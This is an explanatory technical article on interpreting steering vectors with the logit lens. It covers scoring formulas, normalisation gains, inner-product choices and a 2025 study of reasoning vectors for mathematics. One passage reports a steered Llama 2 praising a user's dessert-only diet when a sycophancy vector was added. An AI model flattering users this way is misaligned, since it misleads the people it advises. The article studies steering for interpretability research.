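# Reading learned vectors with the logit lens: do trained directions match interpretable groups of tokens?

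## What a learned vector is and how the logit lens reads it

A language model predicts the next word of a text by representing the text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Adding the same extra vector to these internal vectors can change how readily the model agrees with a user, for instance, or how often it gets a sum right. A learned vector is one that a training procedure has found for this purpose. It often contains several thousand numbers, which a person can't interpret by looking at them, so researchers have looked for ways to turn them into words.

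The logit lens reads a learned vector by multiplying it by the matrix the model uses to turn its own final state into word scores, then listing the highest-scoring words. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did this with vectors trained on school mathematics and found programming terms at one layer and words like "because" and "therefore" at another. Such lists are easy to make, but what they show about a vector depends on how the model uses that matrix and on what happens between adding the vector and computing the scores.

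### From text to scores

Text enters a model as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work described here, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest model, 48 in the largest). Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

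Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each position the residual stream, and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

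After the last layer, a final normalisation rescales the state to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a gain, a number learned in training. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised state with a token's row is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

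People who project vectors onto the vocabulary often leave out the normalisation. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) do so in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, on the ground that it changes magnitudes and not directions. That is true of the rescaling, which multiplies all coordinates by the same factor, but the gain stretches some coordinates more than others. Leaving out the gain can therefore change the order of the tokens, unless one first multiplies it into W_U. Elhage and colleagues note that one can merge the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling.

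Projecting a vector through W_U shows which tokens the vector would push the model to write. These can differ from the tokens the vector resembles at the input. W_U doesn't simply map a vector back to the token it came from, even though GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The model predicts the next token, and Elhage and colleagues point out that a token's embedding, sent straight to the output, mostly contributes statistics about what tends to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

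### Computing a steering vector and training one

A steering vector is any vector added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. The model runs as usual up to a chosen layer, the vector is added to the state at chosen positions, and the remaining layers run on the altered state. The vector is usually multiplied by a number first to set its strength. The model's weights don't change. Methods differ mainly in where the vector comes from.

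A vector can be computed by subtraction. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and recorded the model's state at that letter at one layer. They then subtracted the state for the opposite answer from the state for the answer showing the behaviour. The steering vector is the average of these differences over many questions. Computing it requires only ordinary runs of the model, with no training, and took them less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. In their example for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, a user proposes eating only dessert. Llama 2 praised the plan when the vector was added and declined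 to recommend it when the vector was subtracted.

A computed vector is named for what its contrast was meant to capture, but adding the vector to a model does not always have the expected effect. On multiple-choice questions put to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the corrigibility vector (corrigibility is the willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the sycophancy vector to the same model slightly lowered the probability of the matching answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

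A learned vector is trained by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. Training starts with arbitrary numbers, runs the model with the vector added, and measures how far the output falls short of a goal. The gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering each number would reduce the shortfall. Training adjusts all the numbers accordingly and repeats the process, thousands of times if necessary. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), an early example, searched for the vector that made GPT-2 most likely to produce a given sentence, and tested several places to insert it, from the embedding to the point just before the output. Sinii and colleagues instead trained a separate vector for the end of every layer, all at the same time. Each of these vectors can adapt to what the others do, while a single-layer vector is trained alone.

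That work trained the vectors with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. For each mathematics problem, the model writes several candidate solutions. A program checks the final answer, which must be in a marked box, and gives one point if it is correct and zero otherwise. Training then adjusts the vectors to make solutions that earned the point more likely.

According to the training record, the vector raises a score, but such a reward includes nothing about causal connectives, programming, or checking one's work. This makes a learned vector interesting to read. It also makes the reading hard to check, because the record contains no label to compare with the words the lens produces.

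### A lens made for states

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using the largest GPT-2 model. That model multiplies the vector from its 48th and final layer by a matrix to get a score for each token. The vector from the 12th layer has the same length, 1,600 numbers, so one can multiply it by the same matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and see which tokens score highest.

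The intermediate readings mostly made sense. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, but later layers gave guesses of roughly the right sort, which moved close to the model's final answer well before the last layer. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first showed "oreceptor" and only later the correct "oregressive". In another test, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The information needed to copy it must have been present in earlier layers, in some form that the projection did not turn into a top-ranked token. nostalgebraist presented the lens as a partial view for this kind of reason.

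The method has no mathematical guarantee either. A network could rotate its vectors from one layer to the next and still make exactly the same predictions, but the lens would produce gibberish. The residual stream probably helps explain why the lens works on GPT-2, since each layer only adds to a running sum and is therefore unlikely to change the coordinates much. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly released models, and that even where it seems to work, layers may represent the same feature in different ways.

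A steering vector is the difference between two states, one with the vector added and one without, so its top tokens mean something different from a state's. Projecting it is still valid because matrix multiplication distributes over sums. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the logits of state plus vector equal the logits of the state plus those of the vector. The projection therefore gives the vector's direct effect, which is how much it would raise or lower each token's logit if it went straight to the output.

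Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, make the same point in terms of probability. Adding a vector multiplies each token's probability by a factor specific to that token, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one. As an invented example, suppose a vector adds 3 to the logit of "therefore" and 0.5 to that of the comma, and leaves all other logits unchanged. If "therefore" had a probability of 1 in 100,000, it rises about sixteenfold and is still negligible. If the comma had a probability of 40%, it rises to about 52%. "Therefore" is at the top of the vector's token list, but the vector affects the text mainly by making the comma more likely.

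The top tokens of a vector are the ones whose logits it raises most, regardless of how likely the context already made them. The list is therefore the same for every text and does not predict what the model will write. The bottom of the list also matters, because a vector can lower some logits as much as it raises others.

Reading a learned vector differs from reading a state in two further ways. When we read a state, we can compare the result with the model's actual prediction at that position, and nostalgebraist could watch the guesses converge on it. For a vector, there is nothing to compare with until someone runs the model with and without it and measures the probability shift, the change in next-token probabilities. Also, if the vector enters below the last layer, the later layers respond to the altered state. The projection leaves out what they add in response, called the indirect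 effect, as Sinii and colleagues acknowledge among the limitations of their own reading.

### Trained numbers read as words

Researchers were already interpreting other trained parameters as words before steering vectors were introduced. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) studied soft prompts in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. A prompt is text placed before the input to tell the model what to do. A soft prompt replaces that text with vectors, 100 by default, which gradient-based training adjusts while the model (here Google's T5) stays frozen. To interpret the trained vectors, they looked up the nearest tokens in the embedding matrix, comparing only direction. This method matches vectors to tokens at the model's input, whereas the logit lens reads them at its output.

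The five nearest tokens of a single prompt vector tended to form tight groups, such as variants of "technology", or "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The nearest tokens of random vectors from the same space did not. Read as a sequence, however, the prompts were mostly uninterpretable. Words like "science" and "engineering" turned up often in prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions of which about a fifth concern nature and science. Lester and colleagues suggested that the prompt may prepare the model for a subject area, but offered this as a guess that needed more work. They also found the names of the answer categories among the nearest tokens. This is weaker evidence where training had started from those names, but they also appeared after random starts.

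Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested whether a soft prompt's nearest tokens must relate to the task it was trained for. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and added a penalty that pulled each prompt towards a chosen text, which was either one of 32 instructions for unrelated tasks or one of 30 random sentences. For sentiment in movie reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9% on average, while the nearest tokens matched the irrelevant text almost word for word (an overlap score of 98 out of 100). The relative loss in accuracy was somewhat larger on the other tasks, up to 2.3%. A prompt can thus perform well on one task while its nearest tokens spell out instructions for another. This shows that good performance barely constrains the nearest tokens, so one cannot infer the task from them without further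 evidence. It does not show that ordinary training produces misleading neighbours, since the penalty was designed to produce them here.

Geva and colleagues' work on feed-forward layers is closer to the logit lens. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed value vectors, which the model learned in its original training. Only the weights depend on the input. The researchers projected value vectors onto the vocabulary, and graduate students looked for patterns among each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens, counting a pattern only if at least four tokens shared it. They could tie about 37% of the tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 55% in a second model, trained on Wikipedia text. Both figures were well above those for random vectors. One GPT-2 vector gave high scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another to a set of relative pronouns.

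The same annotators had much less success with the summed output of a whole layer. Excluding stopwords and punctuation, they could match only 12% of its top tokens to a concept in GPT-2 and 20% in the other model. Learned steering vectors may be similarly hard to interpret, because their training doesn't require each one to represent a single concept, and a vector that combines several may resemble the summed output more than its individual components.

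Geva and colleagues also tested whether a vector's top tokens predict its effect on the model's output. They picked ten value vectors whose top tokens were harmless words such as "safe" and "thank", fixed their weights at a high level, and let GPT-2 continue 1,225 prompts known to provoke abuse. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the text became somewhat less fluent. When an automatic toxicity grader chose ten vectors by their tokens instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. The top tokens did predict an effect here, but how well depended a good deal on whether people or the grader read them.

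Dar and colleagues extended the projection to all of a model's weights. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 further on movie reviews, projected the differences between the new and old weights, and found words that express opinions about films. This experiment comes closest to reading a learned steering vector, which is also a change produced by training.

### Two claims to keep apart

Someone who projects a learned vector and reports, say, a list of causal connectives may be claiming that the top tokens form a token family, a group with a shared meaning or use. Or they may be claiming that this family describes what the vector makes the model do. The first claim concerns only the vector and W_U, so one can test it without running the model on any text. The second is about behaviour, and even a coherent list of tokens can't settle it, because later layers may change the vector's effect.

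Either claim can hold without the other. The soft prompts of Khashabi and colleagues spelled out readable text unrelated to their task, and a vector could improve a model's arithmetic through its indirect effect even if its top tokens form no recognizable group. The toxicity experiment supports the second claim for vectors that people chose because their words were clear. Sinii and colleagues move from the first claim to the second when they go from a list of words about correctness to the suggestion that the model verifies its reasoning steps, and that move needs separate evidence.

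## Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

To project a learned vector, one takes its trained values unchanged, decides how to handle the model's final normalisation, multiplies the result by W_U, and sorts the vocabulary by score. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one of the models that Sinii and colleagues used, the vector has 4,096 numbers and W_U has 128,256 rows, so the projection takes about half a billion multiplications. An ordinary computer finishes these in a fraction of a second.

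Reversing the sign of the vector reverses the sorted list of tokens, so someone who reads only the top ignores half of the result. Sinii and colleagues collected the top 50 tokens of each vector. In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) read both ends of the list for vectors that separate machine-written from human-written text. Words like "anyway" and "basically" at the bottom helped them as much as "utilizing" at the top.

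They also left the scores as raw logits instead of turning them into probabilities, which makes sense for any vector. Applying softmax would give the model's prediction if its final state were the vector alone, but no text produces such a state. The tokens would stay in the same order, but the top few would look more dominant than they are.

### Four scores and a toy model

Let s be the learned vector, u a token's row in W_U, and G the diagonal matrix that holds the gains of the final normalisation. Researchers have used several scores:

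- The plain dot product, u·s, leaves out the normalisation altogether, as Dar and colleagues did.
- The gain-weighted dot product, u·Gs, first multiplies each coordinate of s by its gain.
- Cosine similarity, u·s / (‖u‖‖s‖), divides the plain dot product by the lengths of the row and the vector, which leaves a number between −1 and 1. Sinii and colleagues used this score, without gains.
- The remaining option is to send s through the whole final normalisation, as if it were a state, and then multiply by W_U. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva did this, and so did Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*.

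The choice can matter a lot. In an invented model with two coordinates and three tokens, the vector is s = (1, 1) and the gains are 0.5 and 2.

| Score | A = (3, 0) | B = (1, 1) | C = (0, 2.5) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | A |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | B |
| Gain-weighted dot product | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | C |
| Cosine, gains applied to the vector | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.97 | C |
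| Cosine, gains applied to the rows | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 | B |

A ranks first by plain dot product because its row is the longest. B points in the same direction as s, so its cosine is 1. Applying the gains puts C first, because they halve the coordinate that A depends on and double the one that C depends on.

Multiplying the gains into the vector gives the same dot product as multiplying them into the rows, but a different cosine similarity, as the last two lines of the table show. The cosine differs because the gains change the length of whatever they multiply. "Cosine similarity with the gains included" could therefore describe either of two methods.

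How much the lists differ in a real model depends on how uneven its gains and row lengths are. Computing all the lists takes seconds, so one can measure the difference directly.

### Normalising the vector itself

Whether it is safe to send s through the final normalisation depends on the kind of normalisation. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then applies the gains. If s has d coordinates, the result is √d·Gs/‖s‖. The factor √d/‖s‖ is the same for every token, so the ranking is identical to that of the gain-weighted dot product. The examples that Xenos and colleagues print come from Gemma 2 and Qwen3, and so amount to gain-weighted rankings. What the procedure discards is the vector's length. A vector twice as long gets the same scores, and one can't use them to compare how hard the vectors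 at two layers push. (Gemma's code stores each gain minus 1, so anyone who copies the stored numbers into G has to add the 1 back.)

GPT-2 and GPT-Neo use layer normalisation, or LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, applies the gains, and finally adds a learned bias b. A token's score then has two parts:

u·G(s − mean)/σ + u·b

The second part doesn't contain s, so tokens whose rows point along the bias get the same boost in every reading, even if the vector is random. If ten vectors from a GPT-Neo model share some of their top tokens, the bias is one possible reason. The bias isn't part of the vector's direct effect, because the model adds it with or without the vector and it cancels in the difference between the two.

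The bias also means that the bottom of the list for s is not exactly the top of the list for −s, because reversing s reverses the first part of the score but not the bias part. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva treat the bottom-ranked tokens as belonging to the reversed vector, which is exact for the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested but only approximate for GPT-Neo, their main model. Subtracting the scores of a vector of zeros, which consist of the bias part alone, corrects this.

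Subtracting the mean, however, should stay in the calculation, because a model with LayerNorm subtracts the mean from every state. Adding the same number to all coordinates of a state therefore doesn't change the model's output. If the toy model used LayerNorm, subtracting the mean would reduce s = (1, 1) to zero, and its token list would depend only on the bias.

LayerNorm also distorts the scores of short vectors, because it adds a small constant (0.00001 in GPT-Neo) to the variance of the coordinates to avoid dividing by zero. A vector of length 1 with 2,560 coordinates has a variance of up to about 0.0004, so the constant hardly matters. For a vector a tenth as long, the variance is at most 0.000004, and the constant cuts the vector's part of the score roughly in half without changing the bias's part.

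### What a reading without the state leaves out

The model never normalises the vector by itself. It normalises the state with the vector added, and the result depends on the state. Suppose the vector enters just before a root-mean-square normalisation, when the state is h. Without the vector, the logits are √d·W_U G h/‖h‖. Adding s changes h to h + s, and also changes the length by which the model divides. If s is short compared with h, that length grows by about ĥ·s, where ĥ is h divided by its own length. Keeping only the terms of first order in s gives

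logit change ≈ (√d/‖h‖) W_U G (I − ĥĥᵀ) s

The matrix I − ĥĥᵀ removes the part of s that lies along h. Multiplying out the formula gives two terms:

logit change ≈ (√d/‖h‖) W_U G s − (ĥ·s/‖h‖) × (the logits before adding s)

The first term is the gain-weighted scores multiplied by a number that shrinks as the norm of the state grows, so the token list alone doesn't show whether a vector raises a logit by 0.1 or by 3. The list omits the second term, which rescales all the existing logits in proportion. When s points partly along h, the logits shrink, which flattens the distribution as a higher sampling temperature would. They grow when s points partly against h, which concentrates probability on the tokens that were already most likely.

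In the toy model, the second term can reverse the order of the estimated logit changes or reduce them all to zero. With h = (10, 0), the changes are 0.71 for C, 0.28 for B and 0 for A, the same order as the gain-weighted scores. With h = (0, 10), they are 0.21 for A, 0.07 for B and 0 for C, the reverse order. With h = (10, 10), the vector is parallel to the state and no logit changes, although every score in the table is positive.

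In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given state, so the part that the formula removes is small. But a trained vector isn't random, and states from the same model may share a large common component, so the removed part could be larger. Computing ĥ·s on a few hundred real states would show whether the second term is small enough to ignore.

The approximation also requires a short vector, and people often steer with long ones. Xenos and colleagues set the length of the added vector as a fraction of the state's own length, because states differ in length between layers and between models, and they tried fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For vectors of that size, there is an exact formula:

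new logits = (‖h‖/‖h + s‖) × (old logits) + (√d/‖h + s‖) W_U G s

Adding a vector at right angles to the state shrinks the old logits by 0.5% if the vector is a tenth as long as the state, and by 29% if it is equally long. The first-order formula gives no shrinkage in either case. In both formulas, h is the state just before the output, so for a vector added at a lower layer they describe only the direct effect.

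### Row length and the zero point

The dot product of s with a token's row equals their cosine multiplied by both lengths. The length of s is the same for all tokens and doesn't affect the order, but the length of the row does. Tokens with long rows tend to appear at both ends of a dot-product list, since the same angle gives them a larger score, positive or negative. Row length has the same influence inside the model, so ranking by cosine leaves out part of the vector's effect on the logits. For example, if one token has a row of length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.2 with s, and another has a row of length 2 and a cosine of 0.1, s raises the second token's logit twice as much, although the cosine ranks the first one higher.

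The gain-weighted dot product ranks tokens by how far the vector moves their logits, apart from the term that depends on the state. The cosine ranks tokens by how closely their rows match the vector in direction. This can be useful, particularly when a handful of long rows fill every dot-product list, and the cosine's fixed scale makes it easier to compare with chance. Sinii and colleagues describe a large positive cosine as the vector pushing the state towards a token, and a large negative one as suppression. That description fits the dot product better, because the cosine has the same sign as the plain dot product but its size doesn't measure how far the logit moves.

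Even the sign of a token's score doesn't reliably show whether the token becomes more likely, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. To first order, a token's log probability changes by its own logit change minus the average logit change over the vocabulary, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. A token with a positive score therefore becomes less likely if the logits of already likely tokens rise more.

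The same fact makes cosine rankings ambiguous. Subtracting the average token row from every row of W_U shifts all logits by the same amount, so the model's predictions and any dot-product ranking stay the same, but the cosines change. In the toy model, the average row is about (1.33, 1.17). Subtracting it lowers B's cosine with s from 1 to −0.95 and moves B from first place to last, while A, now with a cosine of 0.17, becomes first. The model behaves identically with either version of the matrix, so a cosine reading is incomplete without a note of whether the rows were centred.

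### Is the ordinary inner product the right one?

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. The ordinary, or Euclidean, inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training gives this rule no special status.

Park and colleagues start from the training objective, which depends only on the model's probabilities. Those depend only on the products of the token rows with λ, the vector that the model multiplies by them. If we replace every row u by Au and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is its transposed inverse, the two changes cancel in the product and every logit stays the same. We can also add a fixed vector to all rows, since that shifts all logits equally. These changes can alter the lengths of the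 rows and the angles between them almost arbitrarily without affecting the training objective. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect Euclidean comparisons between concepts to be meaningful. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same invariance.

This is a reason not to read too much into cosines, but it isn't an argument against the logit lens, because the product of a state and a row of W_U stays the same when the coordinates change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the distinction general. A vector added to a state and a set of weights used to read a state are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as a list of d numbers. They transform differently when the coordinates change, and converting one into the other requires choosing an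 inner product. A token's row in W_U is a set of weights that reads the state, so taking its dot product with an added vector doesn't require that choice, but computing the cosine between them does.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva call the vectors in *SV-Detect* steering vectors but never add them to a model. In the main version, the vectors are the weights of a logistic-regression classifier that reads the model's states. Multiplying these weights by W_U compares two ways of reading the state, so the justification for the logit lens doesn't apply. The resulting tokens are those whose rows in W_U resemble the classifier's weights. Treating them as the tokens that the vector would promote also assumes that the weights would work well as a vector added to the model's states.

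Yao and colleagues also propose a test that helps decide whether to include the gains. If rewriting a model's parameters changes a measured quantity but nothing the model computes, that quantity is a property of the particular parameters and not of the model. One can rewrite the final normalisation this way by halving one gain and doubling the matching column of W_U. (If the model also uses W_U for its embeddings, one must first store a separate copy for the input.) For example, the toy model computes the same thing with gains of 1 and 1 and the rows A = (1.5, 0), B = (0.5, 2) and C = (0, 5). The plain dot product ranks A first in the original version and C first in the rewritten one, while the gain-weighted dot product ranks C first in both. This consistency is a better reason to include the gains than how readable the lists look.

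Yao and colleagues accept that the angles between vectors in a trained model are facts about that model, but they argue that anyone who wants to claim more should first show that the angles stay stable across training runs. A cosine measured on a single checkpoint can therefore be correct but support only conclusions about that checkpoint.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues suggest replacing the Euclidean rule with a causal inner product, under which the directions of causally separable concepts are at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. For example, the changes from English to French and from male to female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

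To find one, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its position along one concept tells us nothing about its position along a separable one. This narrows down the candidates but leaves as many free numbers as there are coordinates. They take the simplest option, while admitting that they have no principle for preferring it:

⟨u, u′⟩ = uᵀ Cov⁻¹ u′

Here Cov is the covariance matrix of the token rows over the whole vocabulary. This formula is equivalent to whitening the rows (transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions) and then applying the Euclidean rule. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the whitened form to study how separately a model represents different concepts.

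For a learned vector, the change is smaller than the formula suggests. Whitening the rows requires the opposite transformation of the vector, and the dot product between them comes out the same as before. Only the row length in the denominator of the cosine changes. With ū for the average row, and leaving out a factor that all tokens share, the score becomes

(u − ū)·Gs / √((u − ū)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (u − ū))

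Unlike the ordinary cosine, this score stays the same under all the rewritings described above.

Park and colleagues tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions tended to be related concepts, such as different verb forms. They also used Cov⁻¹ to turn the male-to-female direction between token rows into a vector they could add to the final state. After "Long live the", adding this vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

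In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) examine related results on categories and hierarchies of concepts, and argue that the orthogonality is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. As Yao and colleagues summarise the objection, whitening can itself produce near-right angles, so finding them tells us little about what the model has learned. The objection weakens the case for this particular replacement for the Euclidean rule, but it doesn't restore the rule itself, because the argument from invariance doesn't rely on those measurements. Park and colleagues also say that they don't address the states of intermediate layers, where most steering vectors are added. A whitened cosine is a reasonable second score to report for a learned vector, but so far there is little reason to replace the dot product with it.

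### From scores to a list of words

The entries in a ranking are tokens, and many of them aren't words. "Because" and "because" have separate rows in W_U, and so does each version with a space in front. Sinii and colleagues' list for a near-final layer also contains the Chinese 因为 ("because"), the French "donc" ("therefore") and the German "jedoch" ("however"). So a list of 50 tokens can contain far fewer than 50 different meanings. Sinii and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model translate the foreign tokens, and Xenos and colleagues print English glosses instead of the foreign tokens. Translation makes a list readable but hides how much of it repeats the same word.

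Fragments are harder to interpret. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's lists include "lawy", "nostalg" and "anecd", which have few plausible continuations. But "Salv-", which Sinii and colleagues count among names of people and places, could begin "Salvador", "salvage" or "salvation". A reader who has already noticed several names in the list will tend to read the fragment as another name. A vocabulary may also contain entries that never occur in ordinary text. One of the Gemma 3 lists in *SV-Detect* includes a reserved placeholder token among its ten tokens for the machine-written side.

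Filtering a list of tokens can change which kinds of tokens it contains. To compare four models, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva converted all tokens to lower case, stripped spaces, and dropped tokens that were only punctuation or in which fewer than half the characters were unaccented Latin letters. This is sensible for English text detectors, but applied to the list of Sinii and colleagues, it would keep "donc" and delete 因为. It would also remove the punctuation marks that Vishnyakov and Gaintseva had found typical of human writing on one of their datasets.

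They also warn that readings at a single layer are noisy, and that a token appearing at only one layer is probably an artefact. To compare models, they pooled the top eight tokens from each layer in the last third of the network, keeping the two ends of the list separate. Pooling suits a vector that is supposed to capture the same distinction at every layer. It would be wrong for testing a claim like that of Sinii and colleagues, who report different words at different layers, because it would erase those differences.

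### What to report

Yao and colleagues recommend that researchers studying representations state what kind of object they examine, how they obtained it, where in the model they read it, and what they claim about it. They also advise checking the whole chain of steps, because an assumption made at one step limits every later conclusion.

A report that presents a token list should state the exact model checkpoint, the layer and position at which the vector is added, and whether the vector was trained, computed by subtraction or taken from a classifier. It should also give the formula for the score, showing whether the normalisation gains are included and on which side, whether the calculation subtracts a mean or adds a bias, and whether the unembedding rows were centred. If the list is meant to explain behaviour at a given steering strength, the report should also give the length of the added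 vector and typical lengths of the states it is added to.

The report should also state which tokens were eligible for the list, how many were kept from each end, whether layers were pooled, and who or what cleaned, translated and grouped the tokens. If a language model did this, the report should include the model's version and prompt. Sinii and colleagues print their prompt. The unedited list should appear next to the edited one. Publishing the vector also helps, because anyone who has the model can then compute whichever score they prefer. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the vector takes up about 16 kilobytes per layer.

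## Grouping the top tokens: the 2025 study of reasoning vectors

Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors to help settle a dispute about reinforcement learning. OpenAI and DeepSeek used this kind of training to improve the reasoning of their language models o1 and R1, and credited it with new abilities such as self-reflection. Other researchers argued that the original models already had these abilities and that the training only drew them out. Steering vectors can help test this because the same vectors are added at every position of every text, so they can't contain the solution to any particular problem. If adding them raises accuracy as much as retraining the whole model does, the model probably had most of the necessary skill beforehand.

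This argument assumes that a steering vector can amplify features a network already has but can't create new ones. Sinii and colleagues call this a working assumption. Accuracy alone doesn't show which features the vector amplifies, so they used the logit lens to find out.

### Training one vector per layer

The first version of the work covers four models. Two are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, one general and one specialised in mathematics. The other two are Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, the base model and the Instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for each model once on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and once on MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. They tested the resulting eight sets of vectors on 500 problems from each collection.

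A set for Llama consists of 32 vectors, which contain about 131,000 numbers in total, while the model's 8 billion weights stay frozen. The vectors all started at zero, so they contain nothing left over from their starting values. Some of the soft prompts of Lester and colleagues could contain such leftovers.

During training, the Instruct model attempted each problem 16 times. Each solution scored one if correct and zero if wrong, and this score was compared with the average for the same problem. If 12 of the 16 were correct, for example, the average was 0.75, so a correct solution counted as +0.25 and a wrong one as −0.75. Training then adjusted the vectors to make correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 were correct, or all were wrong, every difference was zero and the problem had no effect on the vectors.

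Training gives every token of a solution the same credit or blame, so a word that appears more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones tends to become more likely, whether or not it helped the model reach the answer. Even if a vector with "therefore" in its token list does make that word more likely, the reason could be that the word often appears in careful solutions, not that writing it makes a solution more careful.

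### How well the vectors work

Sinii and colleagues compared the steering vectors with two other training methods. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the weights frozen and trains small matrices that compute an addition from the model's current activations. This addition can differ from one token to the next, while a steering vector is the same at every token.

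The following table gives the percentage of correct solutions on GSM8K after training on GSM8K, averaged over eight solutions per test problem.

| Model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 78.91 | 73.84 | 76.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 86.49 | 79.89 | 85.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.08 | 76.49 | 70.36 | 74.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 | 85.41 |

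For the Instruct model, the vectors raised accuracy from 66.03% to 87.22%, the same as full fine-tuning. The exact tie is a coincidence, since the choice of 500 test problems can easily move a score by a point or more, but a 21-point gain is far too large to explain that way. The Instruct model also improved on MATH, a harder set of problems that these vectors had not been trained on. Its accuracy there rose from 32.51% to 48.51%, slightly above the 46.65% for full fine-tuning.

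With the other three models, the vectors scored five to seven points below full fine-tuning on GSM8K. Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, the vectors did better than full fine-tuning in five, tied in one and did worse in ten. Their largest lead was with Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH (48.69% against 40.78%). Their largest deficit was with the base Llama trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K (45.24% against 52.12%).

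Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vectors sometimes do better because training so few numbers prevents overfitting, and sometimes do worse because a fixed vector can't adapt to individual tokens. They add that LoRA always closes the remaining gap, which overstates their results. For the base Llama on GSM8K, LoRA recovers about four of the six points, and for the Instruct model it does slightly worse than the vectors.

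Part of the base Llama's rise from 1.08% to 70.36% could come from learning where to put the answer. A solution counts only if the correct answer is in the marked box, and a base model not trained to follow instructions may often leave the box out. Learning the format would explain less of the Instruct model's improvement, since that model already solved two thirds of the problems in the required format before the vectors were trained. The published token lists come from the Instruct model's GSM8K run, where the vectors clearly improved results.

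### How 50 tokens became a topic

For each vector, Sinii and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to group the 50 tokens with the highest cosines. In a two-sentence prompt, they told o3 that it would receive a list of tokens with scores, and asked it to translate the non-English ones and suggest the main topics uniting the largest subsets.

The prompt doesn't mention mathematics or reasoning, so it gave o3 no hint of what the vectors were for. The result would have been much less informative if the prompt had asked for tokens relevant to mathematical reasoning.

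In their prompt to o3, Sinii and colleagues assumed that the list had topics. They did not set a minimum group size, ask how many tokens were left over, or invite o3 to answer that the list had no common theme. Unlike Geva and colleagues, they did not report the share of tokens covered, so a group of nine tokens could be most of what o3 found in a list of 50, or a sample from a much larger group.

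The same prompt could also produce different groups when run again, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Running it several times and keeping only the groups that recur would be an easy check.

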